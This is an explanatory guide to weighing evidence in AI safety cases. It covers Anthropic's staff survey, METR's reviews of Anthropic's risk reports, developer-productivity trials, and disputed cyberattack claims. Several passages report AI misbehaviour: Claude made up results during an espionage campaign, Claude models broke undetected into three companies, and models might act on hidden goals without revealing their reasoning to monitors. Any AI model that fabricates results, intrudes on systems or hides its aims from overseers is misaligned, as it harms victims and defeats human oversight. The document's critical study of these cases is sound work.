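The outside report is far better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but it covers about one week of a two-month incident. The outside investigators did not examine the takeover of the research cluster, so a safety case that cites the takeover still relies on OpenAI's description of its own logs. OpenAI worked with advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of those events.

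## Assessing staff surveys, expert opinion and claims by outsiders

Some evidence in a safety case has no log behind it, only a person who says that something is so. That person might be an engineer who uses the model every day, a biologist who spent a week with it, or the founder of a company that says it broke into the developer's systems. Before relying on such a statement, a reviewer should ask:

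- What could the person observe? An engineer knows what a model did last week but can only guess what it could do with better tools.
- What question did the person answer? A report may present the answer as if it settled a different one.
- What does the person gain or lose if readers believe them?
- Do several reports share one origin?

A reviewer should separate what an expert panel observed from what the developer inferred. Over a dozen experts probed Claude Opus 4.6 on biology before its release. According to the model's system card, they generally agreed that it made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce new ideas. The experts could observe this directly. Anthropic then estimated, with the help of a mathematical risk model, that the help Opus 4.6 would give attackers was below the company's next threshold. A reviewer should attribute that estimate to Anthropic,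 not to the panel.

### The survey behind "very low"

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer use most of its automated tests to rule out that a model could do an AI researcher's job. Opus 4.6 was at or near the ceiling on most tasks in one internal test suite. On another it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's rule-out line of 0.6 for an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that, given better tools and supporting software, the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

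Anthropic wrote in its risk report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low".

At first, eleven people thought such a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five whose answers implied more risk and afterwards reported a count of zero. It had reason to contact them, since several had contradicted themselves, for instance by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

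Anthropic contacted only those five. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, and a conversation might have moved their answers the other way. The follow-up could therefore only reduce the number of worrying answers. Contacting all 16 people, or a random few, would have avoided this bias. METR, which reviewed this part of the risk report in May 2026, added that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

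One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but a missing answer should not be counted as a "no". The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 people had answered "unlikely" and one had given no direct answer.

The most serious flaw was that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey could not distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 45% chance. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in a percentage.

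The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and began by telling staff that their answers were a main input on ruling ASL-4 in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not think it improper to mention the purpose, but suspected that the title and opening made reassuring answers somewhat more likely. Employees also have a stake in the result. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw clear potential for groupthink and professional pressure, although he did not expect the model to be dangerous.

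Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, 15 answers without a "yes" would be compatible with up to 18% of staff saying "yes". The company deliberately chose a mix of heavy and lighter users, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledges the drawback that lighter users know less about what the model can do. Some of the usage also involved earlier versions of the model.

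Anthropic set no pass mark in advance. The system card says only that Anthropic would expect a model over the threshold to get many affirmative answers across most or all parts of the company, so nobody can tell whether five out of 16 would have counted as "many".

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion anyway

METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evidence that was not in the report. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research on its own in the fields that matter. The model had also been public for months without credible reports of it substantially automating any dangerous field. Anthropic had privately shared further material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

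A reviewer can use evidence from months of public use to judge whether the risk is low today, but not to judge whether Anthropic had good grounds for its verdict in February. The model was new then, so that evidence did not exist yet.

METR also objected to the reasoning Anthropic built on the survey. Even a perfect survey would have shown only that the model could not replace an entry-level AI researcher. To conclude that the risk was very low, Anthropic needed two more claims. The first was that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, which METR thought likely but the report did not argue for. The second was that AI cannot speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. METR countered that progress could still accelerate enormously at a company where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people only choose the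 direction.

METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27. The original covers the risk report as it stood, while the updated version leaves out two complaints on the assumption that Anthropic will make certain corrections. The first complaint was about the missing answer. The second was that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but the risk report omitted that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. The other objections and the verdict are the same in both versions.

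METR recommends reading the original. Someone who read only the summary of the updated review would think METR had no issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, when METR had found a significant one. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but did not, and it redacted nothing. It does not appear to have published a reply. The only visible sign of a response is that METR expected Anthropic to make corrections, and it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic made them.

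### How far self-estimates can miss

METR doubted the survey partly because of its own experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

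For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to take 76 minutes with it, thought afterwards that they had taken 80, and took 119. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% time saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The experiment also relied on the programmers' own reports of their working times, and most of them recorded their screens. They could report how long a task took, but they could not observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Measuring "uplift" from AI requires that comparison, and the experiment used random assignment to make it.

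The trial is a reason to give less weight to the answers Anthropic's staff gave about Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show whether they overrated or underrated the model. The programmers in the trial overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff did too, the model was less capable than they thought and the company's conclusion was safer. But the staff answered a different question, about what a model might do in three months with better tools, so they may not have erred in the same direction.

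The 19% figure is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers. With AI, the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time, and the 47 new recruits needed 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

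METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because the developers who gained most tended to stay out of the study. Some refused to do half their work without AI, particularly as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR calls the result very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

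In the follow-up, the estimate for the original developers moved from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that it was "essentially unchanged". METR had written of "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread, and the review seems to have dropped the minus sign. A safety case that cited the review would get the direction of the effect wrong, so the original is worth checking even when a summary looks careful.

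Self-estimates have some value. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the follow-up data and found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they estimated poorly how much.

### Asking better questions

Surveys are cheap and can cover subjects that no experiment does, so developers will keep using them in risk reports. METR (2026) tried to run a better survey, of 349 technical workers, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs that would otherwise not have been worth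 doing. Someone who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week works much faster but may not produce much more value.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have led them to correct their estimates, or to overcorrect. Seven people in the sample reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Most respondents were reasonably consistent from one question to the next, but this doesn't show that their answers were accurate.

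METR recommends that developers ask about value instead of speed when they use surveys to track whether AI is speeding up their research. It also recommends getting enough respondents and surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge more soberly than the people doing the work. Anthropic has at least increased its number of respondents, from fewer than 20 for Opus 4.6 to 130 in a poll about Claude Mythos Preview.

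A developer can also estimate time savings from transcripts of its staff's work with coding agents. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this for seven METR staff and found that AI made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The analysis treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the overall productivity gain, because a tenfold saving on some tasks does not make a person ten times as productive.

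### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting office DOGE, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral had been taking part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. The claim bears on how well Anthropic protects itself and what AI agents can do, both of which a safety case might cover. The support differs for each part of the claim.

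| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Cathedral got into some sales, human-resources and IT systems | Anthropic confirmed it |
| Contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners were in those systems | Anthropic confirmed it |
| The break-in matters for national security | Disputed: Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating |
| Cathedral followed the rules | Disputed: Anthropic says it did not disclose everything it did, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice |
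| Source code and model weights stayed out of reach | Anthropic's word |
| The agents needed less than 12 hours | Cathedral's word |
| The agents worked without much human help | Unchecked |

Anthropic's confirmation of the break-in is the most reliable part, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong reason to deny a break-in if it could. Its assurance about the weights served its interests, and outsiders cannot check it. Cathedral also has a stake, because a famous victim helps it advertise its services. Inc. Russia reports that three federal agencies had recently hired the startup for cybersecurity work.

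Cathedral says its AI agents broke into Anthropic's systems within hours, and TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had tried for several days without success. But by Anthropic's account, the researchers had been attacking Anthropic's own software, while the break-in went through business software from other companies. The agents' faster result may therefore be due as much to an easier target as to their ability. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* notes that the published details are too thin to show how much of the attack the agents carried out alone, or how far it went.

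All three articles draw on the same Washington Post story, which relied on Cathedral's report and Anthropic's statement, so they don't corroborate one another. TechRadar also introduced an error in retelling the story, attributing Cathedral's $1.4 billion valuation to Anthropic. The closest thing to an outside check came from Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

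On this evidence, a reviewer can accept that someone got into Anthropic's business systems through a supplier's software, and can ask whether the same route leads to the model weights. The claim does not establish how capable the agents were.

### Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes a claim that outsiders could not check. The company reported that in mid-September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on other organisations. According to the figures quoted in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, the group went after roughly 30 targets, not always successfully, and the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. Claude also made up some results,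 so the attackers had to check its output.

According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some researchers called Anthropic's report of an AI-automated cyberattack "made up" and others thought it overstated. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers doubts about how autonomous the attack was. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

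The most useful criticism was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The security expert Kevin Beaumont makes this criticism in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, a repost of the BleepingComputer article. If Anthropic had published some indicators, a victim might have found them and confirmed the attack independently.

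The omission doesn't show that Anthropic invented anything. CyberScoop reports that Jacob Klein of Anthropic could not disclose all the evidence that pointed to China. The critics hadn't seen Anthropic's logs, so they could show that the report was hard to verify but not that it was false. LeCun also had an interest in the dispute, since he then worked at Meta, which published open models. Anthropic had an interest both in publishing the report, which advertised Claude's capabilities and the company's vigilance, and in withholding it, because it revealed that spies had got past the company's safeguards.

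Anthropic runs Claude, so it could directly observe what the attackers asked Claude to do and what Claude did. Work that the attackers did elsewhere would not appear in its records, but calculating the AI's share of the work requires knowing how much of that work there was. The figure of 80% to 90% must therefore be partly an estimate. Claude's own messages are poor evidence of which break-ins succeeded, because it made up results, so each success needs confirmation from the victim.

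No victim or outside investigator appears to have confirmed the campaign publicly. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, lists it but describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". The entry may rest entirely on Anthropic's report, so citing both could count one source twice. A safety case could still use the report as a reason to test whether models can run such attacks, but it could not use the 80% to 90% figure as a measurement.

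### What "no credible reports of harm" can show

METR relied on an absence of reports when it accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely a report would have been if the event in question had happened. If that probability is p and false reports are rare, an absence of reports divides the odds that the event happened by about 1 / (1 − p). The odds fall by a factor of about ten if nine in ten such events would have come to light by now, but by a factor of only about 1.1 if one in ten would have.

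For METR's purpose, p was probably high, because many people were using Opus 4.6 and a company that had automated a field of research would be tempted to boast about it. The exceptions are people with a reason for secrecy, such as a government using the model for weapons research.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its AI models. The earliest happened in April, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* reports that Claude breached all three organisations undetected. Until Anthropic scanned its transcripts, anyone could have truthfully written that there were no credible reports of Claude breaking into real companies.

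In March 2026, METR (2026) counted weeks of public use without major incidents as one reason to accept Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. At the time, Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of that model. The break-in happened during testing, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But it was weaker support than it seemed, because the lack of known incidents partly depended on how hard anyone had looked for them.

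Outsiders also cannot report problems they can't see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The filters were only introduced in May 2025, so the gap must have been open when Anthropic published its February report.

A reviewer who reads "no credible reports" should therefore ask who would have noticed the harm, whether they would have traced it to the model, and whether they would have told anyone. Six months may be too short for a victim to discover a spy, even though it is long enough for a company to announce a product. Even when a lack of reports is good evidence, it covers only the model as people used it. If a public model runs behind filters, a lack of reports is little evidence of what someone could do with stolen weights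 and no filters.

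## Labelling forecasts, threat models and assumptions

When METR judged Claude Opus 4.6 in May, it could cite months of public use. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no such record. The developer's conclusion covers how people will later use the model, with tools that may not exist yet, and sometimes covers the next models too. The harm may also be one that nobody has seen or that is too rare for any test to measure.

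Every safety case contains some speculation, in its forecasts, threat model and assumptions. Forecasts are statements about what will happen. The threat model describes who or what could cause the harm, and by which steps. Assumptions are claims that the argument depends on but nobody has shown to be true. A reviewer can't ask a developer to delete all the speculation, but can ask for it to be labelled so that nobody mistakes it for a finding.

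### Making a forecast usable

The invented report on model M contained the sentence "Attackers are unlikely to close the gap before our next report." A more usable version would be:

> We assume that new tools will not raise M's success rate on our defended range to 5% before June 30. Over the past year, new public tools raised our two previous models' success rates on easier ranges by less than 10 percentage points. On the first of each month, we will run M 59 times with the best public tools. If it succeeds even once, we will treat the assumption as false and restrict access to M within a week.

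A reader now knows what the developer assumes, why, what would overturn the assumption and when someone will check. The grounds are weak because they come from easier ranges, and a reviewer can object to that. It should also be possible to observe that an assumption is wrong before the harm occurs, whereas a real attack with M would disprove this one only afterwards.

The dates of the checks matter as much. An Anthropic index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt with human oversight. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. An indicator that rises this fast could pass both a warning level and a dangerous one between two of the company's risk reports.

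A forecast about a threshold should also quote the threshold, because the wording can change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic can change its policy at any time. The company updated its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August reports.

Each step of a threat model needs its own label. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's documents, describes one in which AI systems automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Progress in AI then speeds up further progress, and rapid change in fields such as weapons or AI itself upsets the global balance of power. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists have speculated about self-improving machines for decades. Some of this is no longer speculation. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's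 codebase in September 2026, according to company records cited by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Good evidence for that figure doesn't strengthen the case for the later steps. The resulting speedup in research is an estimate, the continuing feedback loop is a forecast, and the upset balance of power is conjecture.

### The assumptions that evaluations need

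In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. The paper distinguishes present models, which testers can run, from future ones, whose abilities they have to infer. For future models, testers usually look for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

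| Models | Evaluations assume that | Can developers justify it, according to Barnett and Thiergart? |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Testers have considered every route to harm | Perhaps for misuse by people, but it is much harder for an AI acting on its own |
| Present | A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous one | Perhaps for misuse, but it is unclear how for an AI acting on its own |
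| Present | Testers get the model's full ability out of it | Perhaps for misuse, if testers have tools that attackers lack, but it is unclear how for an AI acting on its own |
| Future | Testers have considered every route to harm open to the next models | Not yet for misuse, and not feasibly for an AI acting on its own |
| Future | The test tasks measure the precursor | Same difficulties as for present models |
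| Future | The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor | Not rigorously at present |
| Future | Testers get the full precursor ability out of the model | Same difficulties as for present models |
| Future | The gap between precursor and danger is long enough to act in | No |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers must report it honestly |
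| Future | Forecasts based on the evaluations are accurate | Not yet, because there is no track record |

The distinction between misuse and autonomous AI matters for most of the table. To assess misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at finding what a model can do. An AI acting on its own might use a method that no human would think of, and might not need the skill that the test measures.

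The sequel, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, illustrates the problem with elicitation. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the instances of a common kind of memory flaw. With new supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Even the favourable verdict on misuse depends on security, because attackers who steal a model's weights can do almost everything the testers can.

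Barnett and Thiergart also describe two ways that precursors can fail to give warning. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so quickly that it arrives before the next test. Or a single underlying change may produce both at once, in which case even constant testing would give no warning.

They propose that regulators could stop development if a developer's justifications are inadequate. They think developers can't currently justify several of the assumptions at all, so this rule, applied strictly, would stop any developer whose case for future models depends on evaluations. A developer could reply that its case depends on safeguards and monitoring instead. The sequel is compatible with that reply, because it recommends stronger security and monitoring, but it says there is no adequate answer yet to what should replace evaluations.

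Publishing the assumptions is the easier part of the proposal to defend, because it takes little effort and shows reviewers what to check. Whether to halt when an assumption lacks support depends on how likely it is to be false and how much harm would follow, compared with the harm halting would cause. Neither paper estimates these.

### What has happened since 2024

Developers now declare more of their assumptions, and the EU Code requires its signatories to do so for some forecasts. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Stating a scope is a good way to limit a forecast, because a new model outside that scope requires a new argument.

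Anthropic goes further in its August 2026 risk report. In the chapter on misaligned models, it makes "Threat modeling is sufficient" a numbered claim that it has to defend. One limitation it lists is that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, which is the doubt Barnett and Thiergart raised about the gap.

The justification is less developed than the labelling. The report spends only about two pages on its numbered claim about threat modelling. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged. If the doubt about sudden changes is serious, labelling it should affect something, such as the stated confidence or the date of the next check.

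Forecasters have also begun to build a track record, and so far it isn't good. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve its Zero Energy range. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Both forecasts seem to have underestimated AI. But the economists and machine-learning researchers who predicted large time savings in METR's 2025 trial overestimated it, so a reviewer can't correct forecasts by adjusting them all in the same direction. These examples are too few to judge forecasting in general, but they do support Barnett and Thiergart's doubt that developers can rely on it yet.

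### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. The LessWrong page *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains this as two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches the threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

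In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, and that research was significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

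The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

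That criticism is fair, because no one can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The evidence therefore could not establish whether Anthropic was above or below the limit. With Claude Opus 4, the company had treated a score just under its limit as too close to rule out the danger, but in August 2026 it told the public that a result even closer to the limit was below it.

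In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. METR did not conclude that the models had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a personal comment that thezvi quotes, saying that it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra had read Anthropic's policy alongside METR's separate *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put the current pace of improvement at about twice the earlier one.

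On the day METR published, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. He also promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed speed-ups.

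Under the rules for sorting evidence, Anthropic's statement is a forecast. It gives the company a reason to add the planned safeguards, but a reviewer can't cite it as proof that AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. It doesn't confirm METR's view of the July models either, because Anthropic's statement is about later models.

Anthropic's interests as a forecaster are mixed here. In an earlier version of the same filing, which Rai quotes, it told investors that its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development" and strengthening its lead. The safety policy treats faster progress as a danger sign, but it is also a selling point in a share offering. Admitting to the threshold was therefore less clearly against the company's interest than OpenAI's announcement about Astra. But companies can be sued for misleading investors, which gives them a reason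 to be careful.

To make the forecast checkable, a reviewer would ask what date Anthropic expects to observe the doubling by, and what result would lead it to revise the forecast. The index of work that Claude leads could help, but it measures who does the work rather than how fast the work goes, which is what the threshold concerns. A company could hand half its tasks to AI without speeding up much if it still had to wait for the same slow experiments.

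### When a forecast should be enough

Removing safeguards can require much more confidence than adding them. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards that would prevent it. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance of catastrophe without them is above 1%, so a forecast of 10% justifies adding them. The same forecast gives a 90% chance of no catastrophe without them, but removing them would be justified only if that chance were above 99%.

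So a reviewer can apply one rule to both decisions and still accept a forecast as grounds for adding safeguards but reject it as too weak for lifting them. Lifting them would require a forecast that the chance is below 1%, and forecasters have no track record that could support such a number. By the formula for clean trials, showing that fewer than 1% of such forecasts fail would take 299 independent forecasts, all correct.

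Timing supports the same conclusion, because better security takes time to build and a developer that waits for an observation may start too late. Barnett and Thiergart write in the sequel that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which someone must act. With autonomous AI, that point may come before release, because training a misaligned model or using it inside the company could already cause harm. They also warn that once a test sets off an alarm, developers will be under pressure to find a quick fix or argue that the science is too immature to justify a halt.

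One argument against acting on forecasts is that safeguards can block legitimate work and some alarms will be false. A version of M with a true success rate of 1%, well below the 5% limit, would fail the monthly check about 45% of the time. Another is that if every worrying forecast brings burdensome restrictions, a developer has a reason to stop making forecasts or to keep them vague. Outsiders also learn less about a company's current models if a threshold can count as met because the company expects to meet it.

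The most serious objection is that safeguards might never be removed. If a developer can lift them only by proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and tests can't prove this, a mistaken forecast has permanent effects. A developer that foresees this will hesitate to add safeguards. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it left open a return to ASL-2, which probably made the precaution easier to adopt.

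These objections are a reason to put an end date on safeguards that rest on a forecast, but they don't make a reassuring forecast any more reliable. When the end date comes, the developer should either show that the danger is still plausible or make the case for lifting the safeguards. On balance, a reasoned forecast should be enough to justify cheap and reversible precautions, and more expensive ones if they take a long time to prepare.

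That case needs tests of the actual model, with elicitation good enough that failing them is evidence the model lacks the capability. It will still include a forecast, because attackers' tools will keep improving after the developer removes the safeguards. The forecast can help decide how long the developer may go without safeguards before it must retest, but it can't replace the tests.

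## Reviewing evidence that the public cannot see

A developer can run good tests and keep every record but still publish very little, because details of how it trains its models could help competitors and details of its tests for weapons capabilities could help attackers. The usual compromise is to let an outside reviewer read the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion.

Readers who can see the evidence need to trust only that the reviewer reported it honestly, because they can redo the analysis and disagree with it. If the evidence is confidential, they must also trust the reviewer's judgement about which items mattered, how to reconcile conflicting results, and whether anything was missing. An honest reviewer can get any of these wrong, and however careful the review, its conclusion is a third-party claim to anyone who hasn't seen the records.

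### What the reviewer should disclose

Readers can't check hidden evidence, but they can check the conditions under which someone else did. A review should state:

- which questions it covers, who chose them and what it leaves out;
- what the reviewer saw, and what the developer declined to show;
- what the reviewer received from the developer, including free use of its models;
- whether the developer could veto the review or redact parts of it;
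- whether the developer used those rights, and what changed as a result;
- which conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see.

The last item shows readers where they can and can't form their own view. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a short statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions.

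A statement about redactions alone isn't enough, because a report that only summarises its evidence has nothing to redact. METR was not asked to comment on any specific redactions in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the staff survey.

METR relies on donations and takes no fee for its reviews, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. It does accept free access and tokens from AI companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

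### Three reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's work on quite different terms.

| | Pilot review, October 2025 | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Acceleration assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | One chapter of the August 2026 risk report | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| What METR saw | Unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers, interviews | The internal version of the risk report only | About 11 weeks of internal data and interviews |
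| Terms | Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had |
| What Anthropic hid | Small parts of its own report | Nothing in METR's review, but some examples in its own report | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot as practice for obligations that Anthropic's policy might later impose. Anthropic published an internal review alongside METR's. METR read the report before and after redaction and asked about matters it left open, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR expected to rely on.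 METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

Anthropic asked METR to judge how extensive the redactions were, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they hid anything material to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and justified. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could tell that the rest of the text was intact. The only hidden items that mattered to METR's assessment were an estimate of how much the computing behind Opus 4 had grown and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentions that METR had received both.

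The access also improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues. The main remaining disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning, and that the report's tests might not reveal this behavior. METR thought this unlikely and still rated the risk low, in part because Opus 4 was not very capable.

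### "Low", on evidence "far from adequate"

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight because they based it only on the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

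A model may be harmless because it would not try to cause a catastrophe, because someone would stop it, or because it lacks the ability. METR accepted the third explanation and found the evidence for the others weak. An argument from inability stops working as models improve, and METR was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk when it came.

Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The statement that Anthropic made no redactions is true of METR's review, but a reader could easily think it also covers the risk report.

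Anthropic did not use its veto either. Its feedback led to minor changes, and METR changed none of its conclusions. An unused veto still matters, because the public sees only the reviews that a developer allows and can't tell how many were blocked. This weakens a favourable review more than a critical one. Here Anthropic allowed a review that called its evidence far from adequate, which is some reason to think that it was not using the veto to suppress criticism.

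### The acceleration assessment

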